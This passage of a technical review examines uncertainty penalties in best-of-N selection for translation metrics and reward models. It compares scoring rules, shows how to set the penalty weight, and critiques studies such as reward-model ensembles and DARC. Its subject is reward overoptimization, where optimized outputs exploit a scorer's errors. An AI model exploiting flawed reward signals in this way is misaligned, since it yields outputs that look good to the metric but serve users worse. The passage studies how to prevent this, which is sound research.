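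A simpler solution is to treat the entire best-of-N selection as the unit. The developer runs the selection on several hundred held-out sources, pays for one human rating of each winner, and computes t from the winners' errors. If a new source is exchangeable with the held-out sources, its winner is exchangeable with theirs. The computed t is valid for only one translation system, one N and one penalty weight, because changing any of them changes which candidates win. In reinforcement learning the system changes at every update, so t goes out of date during training.

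### The TED-talk test

Zerva and colleagues compared the average predicted variance on news and on the less familiar TED talks for three language pairs. Direct prediction gave higher variance on the talks, as it should, for English to Russian and English to German but not for Chinese to English, an exception they tentatively attributed to noisier data. The variance from heteroscedastic regression stayed about the same. The variance from dropout instead fell in all three pairs, as did the ensemble's for English to Russian.

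The paper's tables contradict part of this pattern, which weakens the evidence for it. In the tables, the average variance for English to Russian falls from 0.608 to 0.300 for direct prediction and rises from 0.100 to 0.346 for the ensemble, but the plot shows the reverse. Only dropout's decrease appears in both the tables and the plot. Zerva and colleagues used half of the talks for calibration, and refitting the rescaling on the new domain may explain the conflict, because it adjusts the average variance to the new errors. A repeat of the test should keep the rescaling from the old domain.

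The metric also may not have been worse on the talks. The constant variance is the metric's mean squared error on held-out ratings, and it was lower on the talks in every language pair (0.229 against 0.338 for English to Russian). The correlation between COMET's scores and human ratings was higher too (0.436 against 0.340). If the errors were smaller, the uncertainty should have dropped. A better test would compare the change in uncertainty with the change in error, and would use outputs from an optimized system rather than another kind of human speech.

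### Error correlation among candidates for one source

A penalty can only change a choice if uncertainty differs between candidates for the same source, yet the usual error correlation pools all sources. A within-source version needs several rated candidates per source:

1. For each candidate, compute the signed error μ̂ − q\*.
2. Subtract the average signed error of all candidates for that source. What remains is the candidate's own error, without the part that cancels in a comparison.
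3. Take the absolute value of this own error. Subtract the source's average from it, and do the same with σ̂.
4. Compute the correlation between the two over all candidates.

A made-up example with two sources shows how far the pooled figure can mislead.

| Source | Candidate | σ̂ | Own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| 1 | b | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 1 | c | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 2 | a | 0.14 | +0.16 |
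| 2 | b | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| 2 | c | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Over all six candidates, σ̂ has a correlation of 0.62 with the size of a candidate's own error. That would be excellent by the standards of translation metrics, but it comes entirely from source 2 being harder. Within the sources the correlation is −0.91, and a penalty would favour the overrated candidate, a, in both sources.

A first version of this test needs no new annotation. The English–German MQM data that Glushkova and colleagues used to look for critical mistakes contain nine systems' translations of about 560 source segments in each of two halves. Translations from nine systems probably differ more than nine samples from one system, so a good result on these data would be necessary but not sufficient. For a proper test, annotators would rate samples from the system that the developer plans to optimize. A hundred sources with eight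 candidates each would give a standard error of roughly 0.04, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero. Noise in the ratings pulls the correlation towards zero, so careful MQM ratings are worth the money.

No work on translation metrics seems to have reported this correlation. Zouhar and colleagues generated 200 candidates for each of 2,000 sources per language pair, which would be ideal for measuring it, but they judged the chosen candidates by COMET's full score instead of human ratings.

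The nearest test, *RewardUQ*, concerns reward models. It compares two answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cancel. It ranks methods in a way that favours confident correct comparisons over confident wrong ones, where a comparison is confident if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. However, overlap depends on the gap between the rewards as well as the widths of the intervals. A method that gives every answer the same σ̂, which would be useless as a penalty, could therefore still do well, because comparisons with large gaps are more often right.

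*RewardUQ* also introduces a one-sided calibration error for lower bounds. It groups comparisons by the lower bound on the probability that people prefer one of the answers, and counts only cases where the bound is higher than the share of people's choices that actually went to that answer. The methods scored below 0.01 on the two models whose calibration the paper examines in detail. The measure detects overconfidence, but a bound of zero would score perfectly, so it can't show whether the bounds are too cautious to be informative.

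*InfAlign* (2024) looked at individual prompts more directly, although it did not measure uncertainty. For each of ten prompts, it plotted the rewards of 100 responses against their ranks. The relation between reward and rank differed considerably from prompt to prompt. This is a good reason to subtract each source's average score before pooling, and perhaps to check that the scores have a similar spread across sources.

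### Overrating or error in either direction

The within-source correlation still uses absolute error, so it doesn't show whether the metric overrates or underrates uncertain candidates. To test this, a developer can stop after step 2 above and correlate the signed own error with σ̂, again after subtracting each source's average. A positive correlation means that uncertain candidates tend to be overrated, while a negative one means that the penalty would mostly lower the scores of candidates that the metric already underrates.

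Because scores contain error, high scores tend to be too high and low scores too low. If a metric is also less certain about low scores, a high σ̂ will seem to indicate underrating even when σ̂ is otherwise unrelated to the direction of the error. Comparing only candidates with similar scores removes most of this effect. A penalty can still be useful when the correlation is near zero. Even if errors are symmetric, an uncertain candidate that reaches the top of the pool has probably been overrated, so the test should be repeated on the two or three highest-scoring candidates for each source.

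For reward models trained on preferences, the developer can use preference pairs instead of the signed error. The developer compares how often the higher-scoring answer is also the more uncertain one in pairs the model ranks correctly and in pairs it ranks wrongly. A penalty helps if, among pairs with similar score gaps, this happens clearly more often in the wrongly ranked pairs. This comparison also serves as the within-source test, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt.

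Some published results bear on the direction without settling it. Glushkova and colleagues tried to find the worst 2% of English–German translations by ranking them on the estimated probability that quality lies below a threshold:

Φ((threshold − μ̂)/σ̂)

For translations whose mean is above the threshold, this probability rises with σ̂, so it works much like a penalty. Ranking by this probability identified more of the bad translations than ranking by score alone, except near the very top of the list, where the methods identified about equally many. This result is encouraging, but symmetric errors would also produce it, since translations with a wide spread of errors are more likely to land at either extreme. The ranking also pooled all sources.

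*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports signed errors for process reward models, which estimate after each step of reasoning how likely the final answer is to be correct. Nearly all the errors were overestimates, and they were larger when a weaker model had written the answer or the problems were harder, as with the AIME mathematics competition. When almost every error is an overestimate, an uncertainty estimate that tracks absolute error also tracks overestimation. But a constant overestimate needs no penalty. The paper removed most of the bias by calibrating the reward itself, which left errors roughly centred on zero. Whether uncertainty marks the remaining overestimates is again an open question.

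Using separate upper and lower margins avoids part of the problem. Zerva and Martins trained COMET with quantile regression, which learns chosen percentiles of the human rating instead of a mean and a variance. For the 5th percentile, the training loss is 0.95 per point when the prediction is above the rating and 0.05 per point when it is below. This trains the model to predict a value that only about 5% of ratings fall below, which gives a learned lower confidence bound without assuming that errors are symmetric. For COMET, the intervals had a correlation of 0.34 with absolute error, the highest of the methods they compared, and covered 78% of ratings before conformal correction. Because that correlation pools all sources and ignores the direction of errors, both tests still need to be run on quantile regression as well.

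## Combining score and uncertainty, and setting the penalty

When a metric provides an average score μ̂ and an uncertainty σ̂ for each translation, the two must be combined into a single number for an optimizer to maximize. The best-known way is the lower confidence bound, μ̂ − λσ̂. Other formulas can lead to different choices of translation from the same scores.

### The rules on one example

Suppose five ensemble members score three translations of the same sentence:

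- A: 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.60
- B: 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81, 0.80
- C: 0.88 from all five

In the table, R stands for the individual scores.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ̂ | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, λ = 0.5 | μ̂ − λσ̂ | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | μ̂ − λσ̂² | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Lowest score | min R | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
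| 10th percentile, assuming normality | μ̂ − 1.28σ̂ | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Chance of quality below t = 0.70 (lower is better) | Φ((t − μ̂)/σ̂) | 11% | about 0 | 0 |
| Entropic value, β = 1 | −(1/β) log(average of e^(−βR)) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Leave C aside for a moment. The mean picks A, and the lowest score picks B. With a standard-deviation penalty, the choice switches to B when λ exceeds

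(0.86 − 0.82) / (0.131 − 0.014) ≈ 0.34

With a variance penalty, the switch comes much later:

(0.86 − 0.82) / (0.0172 − 0.0002) ≈ 2.4

So λ = 0.5 is a substantial penalty in one formula and almost none in the other. The variance version also depends on the metric's scale. If the same scores were reported from 0 to 100, the standard-deviation switch would stay at 0.34, but the variance switch would fall to 0.024. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would then cut A's score from 86 to about 0.

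A standard-deviation penalty avoids the problem of units, but its λ still depends on how large the σ̂ values are. Zerva and Martins had to widen the 90% intervals from dropout eightfold, so a λ meant for correctly sized σ̂ would have to be about eight times larger with dropout's σ̂. A λ from one paper therefore can't be reused with another metric without checking both the formula and the scale.

When C is included, every rule in the table picks it, even if all five ensemble members are wrong about it. Catching this shared error requires a different scorer or a human rating. How often real ensembles share errors matters more than which rule is used.

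### When each rule suits

The standard-deviation penalty is the default choice because it works with σ̂ from any source, including a trained error predictor, and because λ corresponds to a stated risk after calibration.

A variance penalty lowers scores only slightly when disagreement is small but sharply when it is large, because doubling σ̂ quadruples the penalty. It resembles the Bayesian shrinkage of Smith and Winkler. When σ is small compared with the spread τ of true quality, shrinkage lowers a score by about (q̂ − m)σ²/τ², which is a variance penalty with λ = (q̂ − m)/τ². For a score 0.2 above the candidates' mean m and τ = 0.1, λ is 20. For scores from 0 to 1, useful values of λ may therefore be far above the 0.5 used by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* for reward models, whose scores have a different scale.

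Coste and colleagues also tested using the lowest score in the ensemble. They argue that an overrated answer can't win on its inflated score as long as one member rates it correctly. This rule has no λ to tune, but the size of the ensemble sets the penalty instead. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. One faulty member can also cause a good translation to be rejected, which is what happens to A if the other four are right.

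The ensemble members also need a common scale. If reward models differ by constant offsets, the same member can give the lowest score every time, so the ensemble works like a single model. Subtracting each member's average score over the candidates removes the offsets.

A low quantile is useful when errors are skewed. Quantile regression can learn it directly, and 100 dropout passes are enough for a rough estimate. Five scores are too few, because their 10th percentile is either the lowest score or, as in the table, equivalent to a standard-deviation penalty.

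As β increases from zero, the entropic value falls from the mean toward the lowest score. For small β it is close to μ̂ − (β/2)σ̂², a variance penalty. That approximation puts the switch from A to B at β = 4.7, but the actual switch comes at about 3.8 because the exponential gives extra weight to A's one very low score. The rule requires the individual scores, so it can't be used with a predictor that outputs only μ̂ and σ̂.

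All these rules treat the candidates separately. Another option is to use the difference between two candidates' scores, which is less uncertain if their errors are positively correlated. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) builds a confidence interval for that difference and declares a winner only if the interval excludes zero. In the example, four of the five members prefer A to B, but comparing the lowest scores doesn't show this.

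### The threshold rule and the worst 2% of translations

The threshold rule suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to publish a translation or send it to an editor. It compares candidates by their risk of falling below a fixed quality. The lower confidence bound is closely related, but it compares the quality that each candidate reaches at a fixed level of risk. Between A and B, the threshold rule picks B for thresholds below 0.815 and A for thresholds above.

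The threshold must not be too high. At t = 0.90, A has a 62% chance of falling short, and B and C are almost certain to fall short. The rule then picks A *because* its score is uncertain, which is the opposite of conservative.

Glushkova and colleagues used this rule to search for the worst 2% of English–German translations. Three annotators marked MQM errors in each translation, and the researchers averaged the results and adjusted them for length. They split the data by document into 5,058 translations for tuning and 5,049 for testing, so there were about 100 bad translations to find. To imitate real use, they gave COMET the output of Prism, a separate translation system, instead of human references.

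They then ranked the test translations by the ordinary COMET score, by the dropout mean μ̂, and by the probability of scoring below a threshold. They had chosen the threshold on the tuning data to maximize the share of bad translations found, averaged over different list lengths. Ranking by this probability caught more bad translations than ranking by the ordinary score, except near the top of the list. It also did better than ranking by μ̂, so averaging the dropout passes can't explain the gain.

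The results appear only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Glushkova and colleagues describe similar recall (the share of bad translations found) but higher precision (the share of the list that is bad) for very short lists. At any given list length, both measures equal the number of bad translations found divided by a constant, so they reflect the same small difference. The experiment supports using uncertainty to flag translations for human editing, but not necessarily to choose among candidates for one sentence.

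### DARC and the size of λ

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, derive a formula for how λ should change with the amount of data. Their setting is chat, where a system chooses among K answers and *n* people have rated each answer on a scale from *a* to *b*. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every answer's true average rating μ satisfies

μ ≥ μ̂ − cσ̂√(log(K/δ)/n) − c(b − a)log(K/δ)/n

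where σ̂ is the standard deviation of its ratings and *c* is a constant. The last term is the same for all the answers and doesn't affect the choice. What remains is a lower confidence bound with

λ = c√(log(K/δ)/n)

λ decreases with *n* because the average of *n* independent ratings has a standard error of σ/√n, so going from five ratings to 20 halves λ. It increases with K because the bound has to hold for all K answers at once, so it may fail for each answer with a probability of only δ/K. This increase is slow. With δ = 0.05, going from 10 answers to 1000 raises λ by 37%.

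The formula is more useful as a guide to proportions than as a guarantee. For five answers with five ratings each, on a scale from 0 to 10, the proof's explicit constants give a λ of about 1.5. But the last term is then 31 points, three times the length of the scale, so the bound doesn't constrain actual quality. Reducing that term to one point would take about 125 ratings per answer. Zou and colleagues call the bound conservative and recommend choosing the coefficient on held-out data.

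The *n* must also count independent human ratings. Ensemble members trained on the same data aren't independent raters, and dropout passes are even less independent. More passes make μ̂ steadier but don't remove the errors that all the passes share, so λ should not shrink as the number of passes grows.

When *n* is the number of repeated scores from a language model judge, it can differ between answers. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) allocates more queries to answers whose scores vary most, which reduces this kind of uncertainty before any penalty applies.

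### Robust optimization

The same penalty follows from another argument. Robust optimization looks for a choice that remains good when the assumed probabilities are somewhat wrong. Here, each of the *n* scores normally has a weight of 1/n. Allow any other weights *q* that add up to 1 and satisfy

n Σᵢ(qᵢ − 1/n)² ≤ ρ

The lowest weighted average these weights can produce is μ̂ − √ρ σ̂, which is a standard-deviation penalty with λ = √ρ.

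For candidate A, λ = 0.34 corresponds to raising the weight of its one low score, 0.60, from 20% to 34% and lowering the weights of the other four. A's average then falls to 0.815, the same as B's worst case. Someone who finds it plausible that about a third of the weight belongs on the low score should therefore choose B.

The equivalence fails for large penalties because they would require negative weights. For A, this happens when λ is above about 1.5. When λ is above 2.0, the bound is lower than all five scores, which no weighting could produce.

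The entropic value has a similar interpretation, but it replaces the fixed limit on the weights with a penalty proportional to their KL divergence from equal weights. A larger β makes the penalty smaller and the result more pessimistic. Zou and colleagues use this value as their main rule. Their most successful variant keeps all answers whose entropic value is within 0.25 of the best, then picks the one with the lowest σ̂.

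### What DARC achieved

Several ratings for every candidate would be too expensive, so Zou and colleagues instead had a language model reword each answer eight times without changing its meaning. They scored the versions with a reward model and took the spread of the scores as σ̂. Each pool contained 16 answers. Five people then rated the selected answers from 0 to 10.

| Selection rule | Average human rating | Raters' standard deviation | Average of the worst 10% of prompts |
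|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean reward | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Dropout mean minus one σ̂ | 7.73 | 0.64 | 7.19 |
| Penalty for atypical answers | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
| Entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| Lowest σ̂ among near-ties | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

All the cautious rules improved on the plain mean. When Zou and colleagues sorted the prompts by how much raters disagreed about the ordinary winner, the gain from the near-tie rule rose from 0.13 points in the lowest fifth to 1.04 in the highest.

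The size of the gain is uncertain, however. The table implies an average improvement of 0.52 for the near-tie rule, but an appendix reports 0.13 for the same rule against the same baseline, using raw human ratings and also 500 prompts. The paper also says the ratings were for MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with far fewer than 500 prompts. The safest conclusion is probably just that the rule improved on the baseline, since both comparisons show a gain.

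Rewording can miss a reward model's bias toward long or flattering answers, because reworded versions that are just as long and flattering will get the same inflated score. Zou and colleagues also tried rewrites that remove padding, flattery and rigid formatting. On prompts chosen to expose such flaws, using half ordinary and half targeted rewrites raised the average of the worst 10% from 6.87 to 7.35, but on all prompts the average rating fell slightly, from 8.08 to 7.96. For translation metrics, the equivalent would be rewrites aimed at known flaws, such as removing a duplicated translation and checking whether the score drops.

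### Ignorance or disagreement

A penalty can target epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the metric has learned, or disagreement among raters, which is one source of aleatoric uncertainty. One DARC example uses a prompt about whether the US firearms agency is a violation against the American people. The response that won under ordinary scoring received ratings of 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4 from five raters. More data could give a very precise estimate of the average of such ratings, but the raters would still disagree.

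Penalizing ignorance corrects for the optimizer's tendency to pick overrated text, and it is needed less as the metric improves. Penalizing disagreement expresses risk aversion, a preference for an answer that nobody hates over one with a higher average. Suppose half of all readers rate one translation 0.90 and half rate it 0.50, while everyone rates another 0.68. The first has the higher average, 0.70, so if these numbers are known exactly, only someone who dislikes the risk of a 0.50 would choose the second. Zou and colleagues separate the two penalties in their theory, where the estimation penalty shrinks with more ratings but the entropic penalty doesn't.

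Their experiment mixes the reward model's ignorance with disagreement among raters. The spread over reworded answers measures how much the model's score depends on wording that shouldn't matter, which is closer to ignorance. The spread does have a rank correlation of 0.65 with rater disagreement, or 0.41 after allowing for the answer's length and average reward. But the model's scores varied widely for one correct answer to a simple riddle, even though raters agreed about it, and were stable for one answer that broke off before its final number, even though raters disagreed about it.

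The rise in the *average* human rating supports the same conclusion. If the selector already knew the average, risk aversion alone should not raise it and would normally lower it a little. More likely, the penalty removed some answers that the reward model had overrated.

For someone optimizing toward a translation metric, the metric's ignorance is usually the right thing to penalize. Rater disagreement about translations is partly annotation noise, and penalizing it would push the system toward safe, literal wording even where a freer translation is better on average. A metric that combines dropout with a predicted variance can partly separate ignorance from disagreement, because the penalty can use only the variance between passes. In the earlier three-pass example, this lowers σ̂ from 0.16 to 0.08 and, with λ = 1, raises the conservative score from 0.64 to 0.72.

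The separation between ignorance and real differences in taste is imperfect. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) points out that reward models in an ensemble can disagree merely because training led them to different but equivalent solutions. As its title suggests, an alternative to penalizing an uncertain score is to consult a stronger judge. This costs more to run, and it can resolve uncertainty that comes from ignorance but not from a real difference in taste.

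### Score distributions from language model judges

A language model that judges text on a scale from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score. Users often keep only the most probable one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean of the distribution predicted human preferences better than the most probable score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) also uses the mean, because very different distributions can have the same most probable score. The mean is risk-neutral, so it does not penalize uncertainty.

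Wang and colleagues then tried two risk-averse rules. One is the 1st percentile. The other subtracts the lower semi-deviation, a standard deviation that counts only scores below the mean:

σ₋ = √(average of max(μ̂ − R, 0)²)

The table shows how often each rule agreed with human preferences, with a tie counted as half.

| Judge and benchmark | Mean | Mean − σ₋ | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.0% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
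| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 83.2% | 83.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 79.3% | 79.9% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 81.5% | 81.4% | 79.2% |

The semi-deviation helped by at most 0.6 points and once did very slightly worse. The 1st percentile suffered from ties because it can take only nine values. On a scale with 99 steps, it came within 0.3 points of the mean for GPT-4o on RewardBench. The small effect is unsurprising because the tests compared fixed answers, few of which exploit the judge's flaws. Wang and colleagues did not test the rules as a training reward.

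A narrow distribution is also weak evidence of a reliable score. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before scoring RewardBench answers, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of the mean also fell, from 88.0% to 87.4%. A λ tuned on scores produced without written reasoning would be too small for scores produced with it. A judge can also output an interval from *a* to *b*. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* converts this interval to a variance of (b − a)²/12 by treating every value inside it as equally likely.

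With several judges, one can merge their distributions before computing a score. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) learn merging weights that vary by example, and find that the best merging method depends on the task and the judges. This is another reason to set the penalty on one's own data.

### Setting λ on human ratings

The theory shows which direction λ should move but gives very little guidance on its value. The following procedure chooses λ by its effect on the selected translations.

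1. Fix the translation system, the number of candidates and the metric, and calibrate σ̂. Changing any of these later can change the best λ.
2. Generate candidates for a few hundred held-out source sentences, and record μ̂ and σ̂ for each.
3. Find a starting value by dividing the typical gap in μ̂ between the top two candidates by the typical gap in σ̂. Try zero, this value, and several multiples of it, and list the winner for each λ.
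4. Ask annotators to rate every distinct winner without telling them which λ selected it. Neighbouring values often pick the same translation, so this takes far fewer ratings than it may seem.
5. For each λ, compute the average difference in human rating from λ = 0 over all the sources, with its standard error. Choose the smallest λ whose result is about as good as the best one, and choose zero if none is clearly better.
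6. Rate the winners for λ = 0 and for the chosen value on new sources. The optimizer's curse applies to the choice among several values of λ, too.

Step 3 uses gaps because a λ based on the size of the scores would change if 10 were added to every score, even though comparisons between candidates would stay the same. Zou and colleagues used the scores themselves when weighting a summary score in their evaluation. They chose λ so that λ times the typical σ̂ matched the typical size of the scores, which gave λ = 1.99.

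The test needs enough sources in which the penalty changes the winner. Suppose the winner changes in 90 of 300 sources, and the difference in human ratings between the old and new winners has a standard deviation of 8 MQM points across those 90. The standard error of the average difference over all 300 is then about 0.25 points, so an improvement of less than half a point would be hard to detect. Adding sources helps more than trying more closely spaced values of λ.

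If the aim is to avoid bad translations rather than to raise the average, step 5 can use the share of winners rated below an acceptable level. This share is unreliable when there are few failures. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets the threshold for a language model judge with a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true failure rate given the number of failures observed. If six of 300 winners are bad, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit is about 4%. A developer who promises at most 3% would need a larger λ or more ratings.

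A fixed λ can also go out of date as the texts change. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) handles a similar problem with toxic chat answers. It continually adjusts the cut-off on a machine toxicity score to keep the average of the worst outcomes, as measured by human toxicity scores, within a limit. The same method could work for λ if annotators regularly rate a sample of the selected translations. If the number of candidates changes before new ratings are available, DARC's formula gives a provisional correction. With δ = 0.05, it increases λ by a factor of about 1.2 when going from 10 candidates to 100.

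## Using a conservative score to choose among candidates

Once λ is set, best-of-N with a conservative score differs from ordinary best-of-N by one subtraction:

1. Generate N candidates for the source and discard any that fail simple checks, such as outputs in the wrong language.
2. Compute μ̂ and σ̂ for each remaining candidate.
3. Output the candidate with the highest μ̂ − λσ̂.

Computing σ̂ can take far more compute than computing the score, but the system can skip it for most candidates. Because σ̂ is never negative, a candidate's conservative score can't exceed its μ̂. The system can therefore sort the candidates by μ̂, compute σ̂ from the top down, and stop when the next μ̂ is below the best conservative score so far. In the earlier example, the penalty lowered the two candidates' scores from 0.90 and 0.84 to 0.75 and 0.79, so the system can stop once the next μ̂ is below 0.79. This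 shortcut always finds the same winner as the full computation. It saves no compute when μ̂ is an average over dropout passes or ensemble members, since the same passes produce both numbers.

The published tests of this procedure concern reward models for chat and mathematics, not translation metrics.

### Five reward models and 12,500 answers

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2023, with models that are tiny by current standards. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters answered general instructions. The gold scorer was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. Coste and colleagues used its choices between pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts to train five reward models of 44 million parameters each. In a second version, they reversed 25% of those choices to imitate disagreement among human raters. All five models were trained on the same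 data and differed only in their random seed.

They tested selection from up to 12,500 answers per prompt. A single large pool is enough to estimate the result for every smaller number of candidates. If the M answers in a pool are sorted from the lowest score to the highest, answer *i* wins in a random subset of *n* with probability

C(i−1, n−1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In a pool of four with n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score of best-of-*n*.

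Even 12,500 candidates amount to limited optimization. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence from the model's ordinary answers is

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 8.4 for 12,500 candidates, and doubling the number adds only about 0.7. Generating and scoring the answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

The minimum of the five scores and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 showed no Goodhart effect, with or without label noise. Their final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for the five reward models used singly when there was no noise, and about 75% higher when there was. The plain mean of the five scores gained about as much without noise, and its gold score started to fall as the number of candidates grew only when there was noise.

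So without label noise, most of the benefit came from having five models rather than from pessimism. Coste and colleagues also mention that a Goodhart effect was difficult to observe in best-of-N without label noise, which leaves little for a penalty to prevent. The percentage gains are hard to interpret because they depend on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary.

Win rates don't have this problem. The next table shows how often each method's final answer got a higher gold score than a single reward model's, with 25% label noise.

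| Size of each reward model | Mean of five | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

At 44 million parameters, the minimum had a win rate of 58.3%. By this measure too, averaging accounts for most of the gain, and the penalty has a clear advantage only with the smallest models. A penalty could still raise the average gold score without changing the win rate much, for instance by removing a few very bad answers.

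The experiment gives a good reason not to rely on a single scorer. The reward model with the highest validation loss (the worst fit to held-out preferences) didn't lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. Developers therefore can't find a safe reward model just by checking its accuracy on ordinary answers.

Their setup is easy for an ensemble in one respect, because they reversed the labels at random. Real raters tend to disagree about particular kinds of text, and every member of an ensemble could learn the same bias from that. The gold scorer is also only a larger reward model. For a prompt asking for the airport closest to Seattle, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all selected answers that name the right airport, but the answers give its distance as 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles, so at least two of them are wrong about the distance.

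### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues replace the ensemble with one extra network. The idea comes from curiosity in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm receives a bonus for reaching situations that a predictor network predicts poorly. They turn the bonus into a penalty and call the method caution.

The reward model stays fixed. Its first ten layers turn a prompt and an answer into a vector of internal features, T(x, y). A smaller predictor network P learns to reproduce those features on ordinary answers, which the language model generates for a set of training prompts. The uncertainty of a new answer is the squared prediction error:

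α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The predictor should be accurate on answers like those it was trained on and inaccurate on unusual ones. Training it requires prompts but no human ratings or correct answers, and computing α takes about as much compute as computing the reward.

The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the scorer was a reward model trained on data from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor learned only from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Yu and colleagues tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder competition problems in MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. They measured accuracy against an answer key. For each method, the table gives the highest accuracy at any N from 1 to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

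| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The reward model shows a clear Goodhart effect on all three tests. The penalty removes most of it on GSM8K, where it raises accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues' table shows accuracy with the penalty dropping 1.5 points from its peak, although they write that it rises steadily with N.

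The 9.6-point gain also depends on a badly chosen N. A developer with an answer key for some problems would notice the decline and generate fewer candidates. At the best N for each method, the gain is 3.3 points, which is still useful. The penalty also makes a bad choice of N much less harmful.

Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K. They write the score as a lower confidence bound, r̂ − λα, but in this experiment λ = 1 means the penalty alone. λ therefore seems to be a mixing weight, which makes the score (1 − λ)r̂ − λα, with both parts rescaled to the same spread. A mixing weight of 0.6 would then correspond to a penalty weight of 1.5 in the usual formula, and 0.8 to 4. The last column shows the results when the predictor had to reproduce the features of a random, untrained network instead of the reward model's.

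| Mixing weight | Best N | N = 512 | N = 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (penalty alone) | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Accuracy changes little for penalty weights between 0.6 and 1, so using a large enough weight matters more than finding the exact value. A developer who started with a small weight, such as 0.2, might conclude that the method hardly works. The paper gives the weight in its main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main GSM8K results.

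A predictor can fit the reward model's features more closely and still give a worse penalty. A simple predictor with a training error of 0.255 reached 81.8% at N = 512, while a more complex one with an error of 0.127 reached 80.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor can also reproduce the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them. Because training error doesn't identify the best predictor, a developer still needs some problems with known answers to choose one.

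### Detecting errors or preferring typical answers

The results on the two harder tests, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, raise doubts about whether the penalty corrects the reward model's errors. If it did, combining it with the reward should work better than using the penalty alone, but on both tests adding the reward made the choices worse. Even on GSM8K, the reward added only 0.8 points at N = 512. The choices depended mostly on the penalty, which favours answers that resemble the model's usual ones.

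The predictor learns which features are common, so its error is large when an answer is unfamiliar. Its training includes no information about where the reward model is wrong, but its error can still be useful because a reward model is most likely to fail on unfamiliar answers. However, a correct answer that uses an unusual method would also receive a large penalty.

Typical answers were also more often correct. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1% accuracy at N = 512, without using the reward's estimate of quality. A single random answer can't have an expected accuracy above 17.3%, because that was the peak for the reward alone and every method gives the same result with one candidate.

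Some of that advantage may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asks the model to put its final number after a row of four hash signs. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong calculation without this marker first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that many answers to easy problems contain the right number in the wrong format, and that the penalty can filter these out. The reward model's 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a formatting problem. Many of those tasks are multiple choice, where guessing would score much higher, so most of the selected answers probably had no gradable final answer.

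Two simple baselines would help to settle this, but the paper includes neither. One discards every answer in the wrong format and then applies ordinary best-of-N. The other is majority voting, which outputs the most common final answer and so also favours typical answers, without any reward model. The paper does compare the penalty with other ways of restraining best-of-N on GSM8K, and reports that combining those methods with the penalty gave results about as stable as using the penalty alone.

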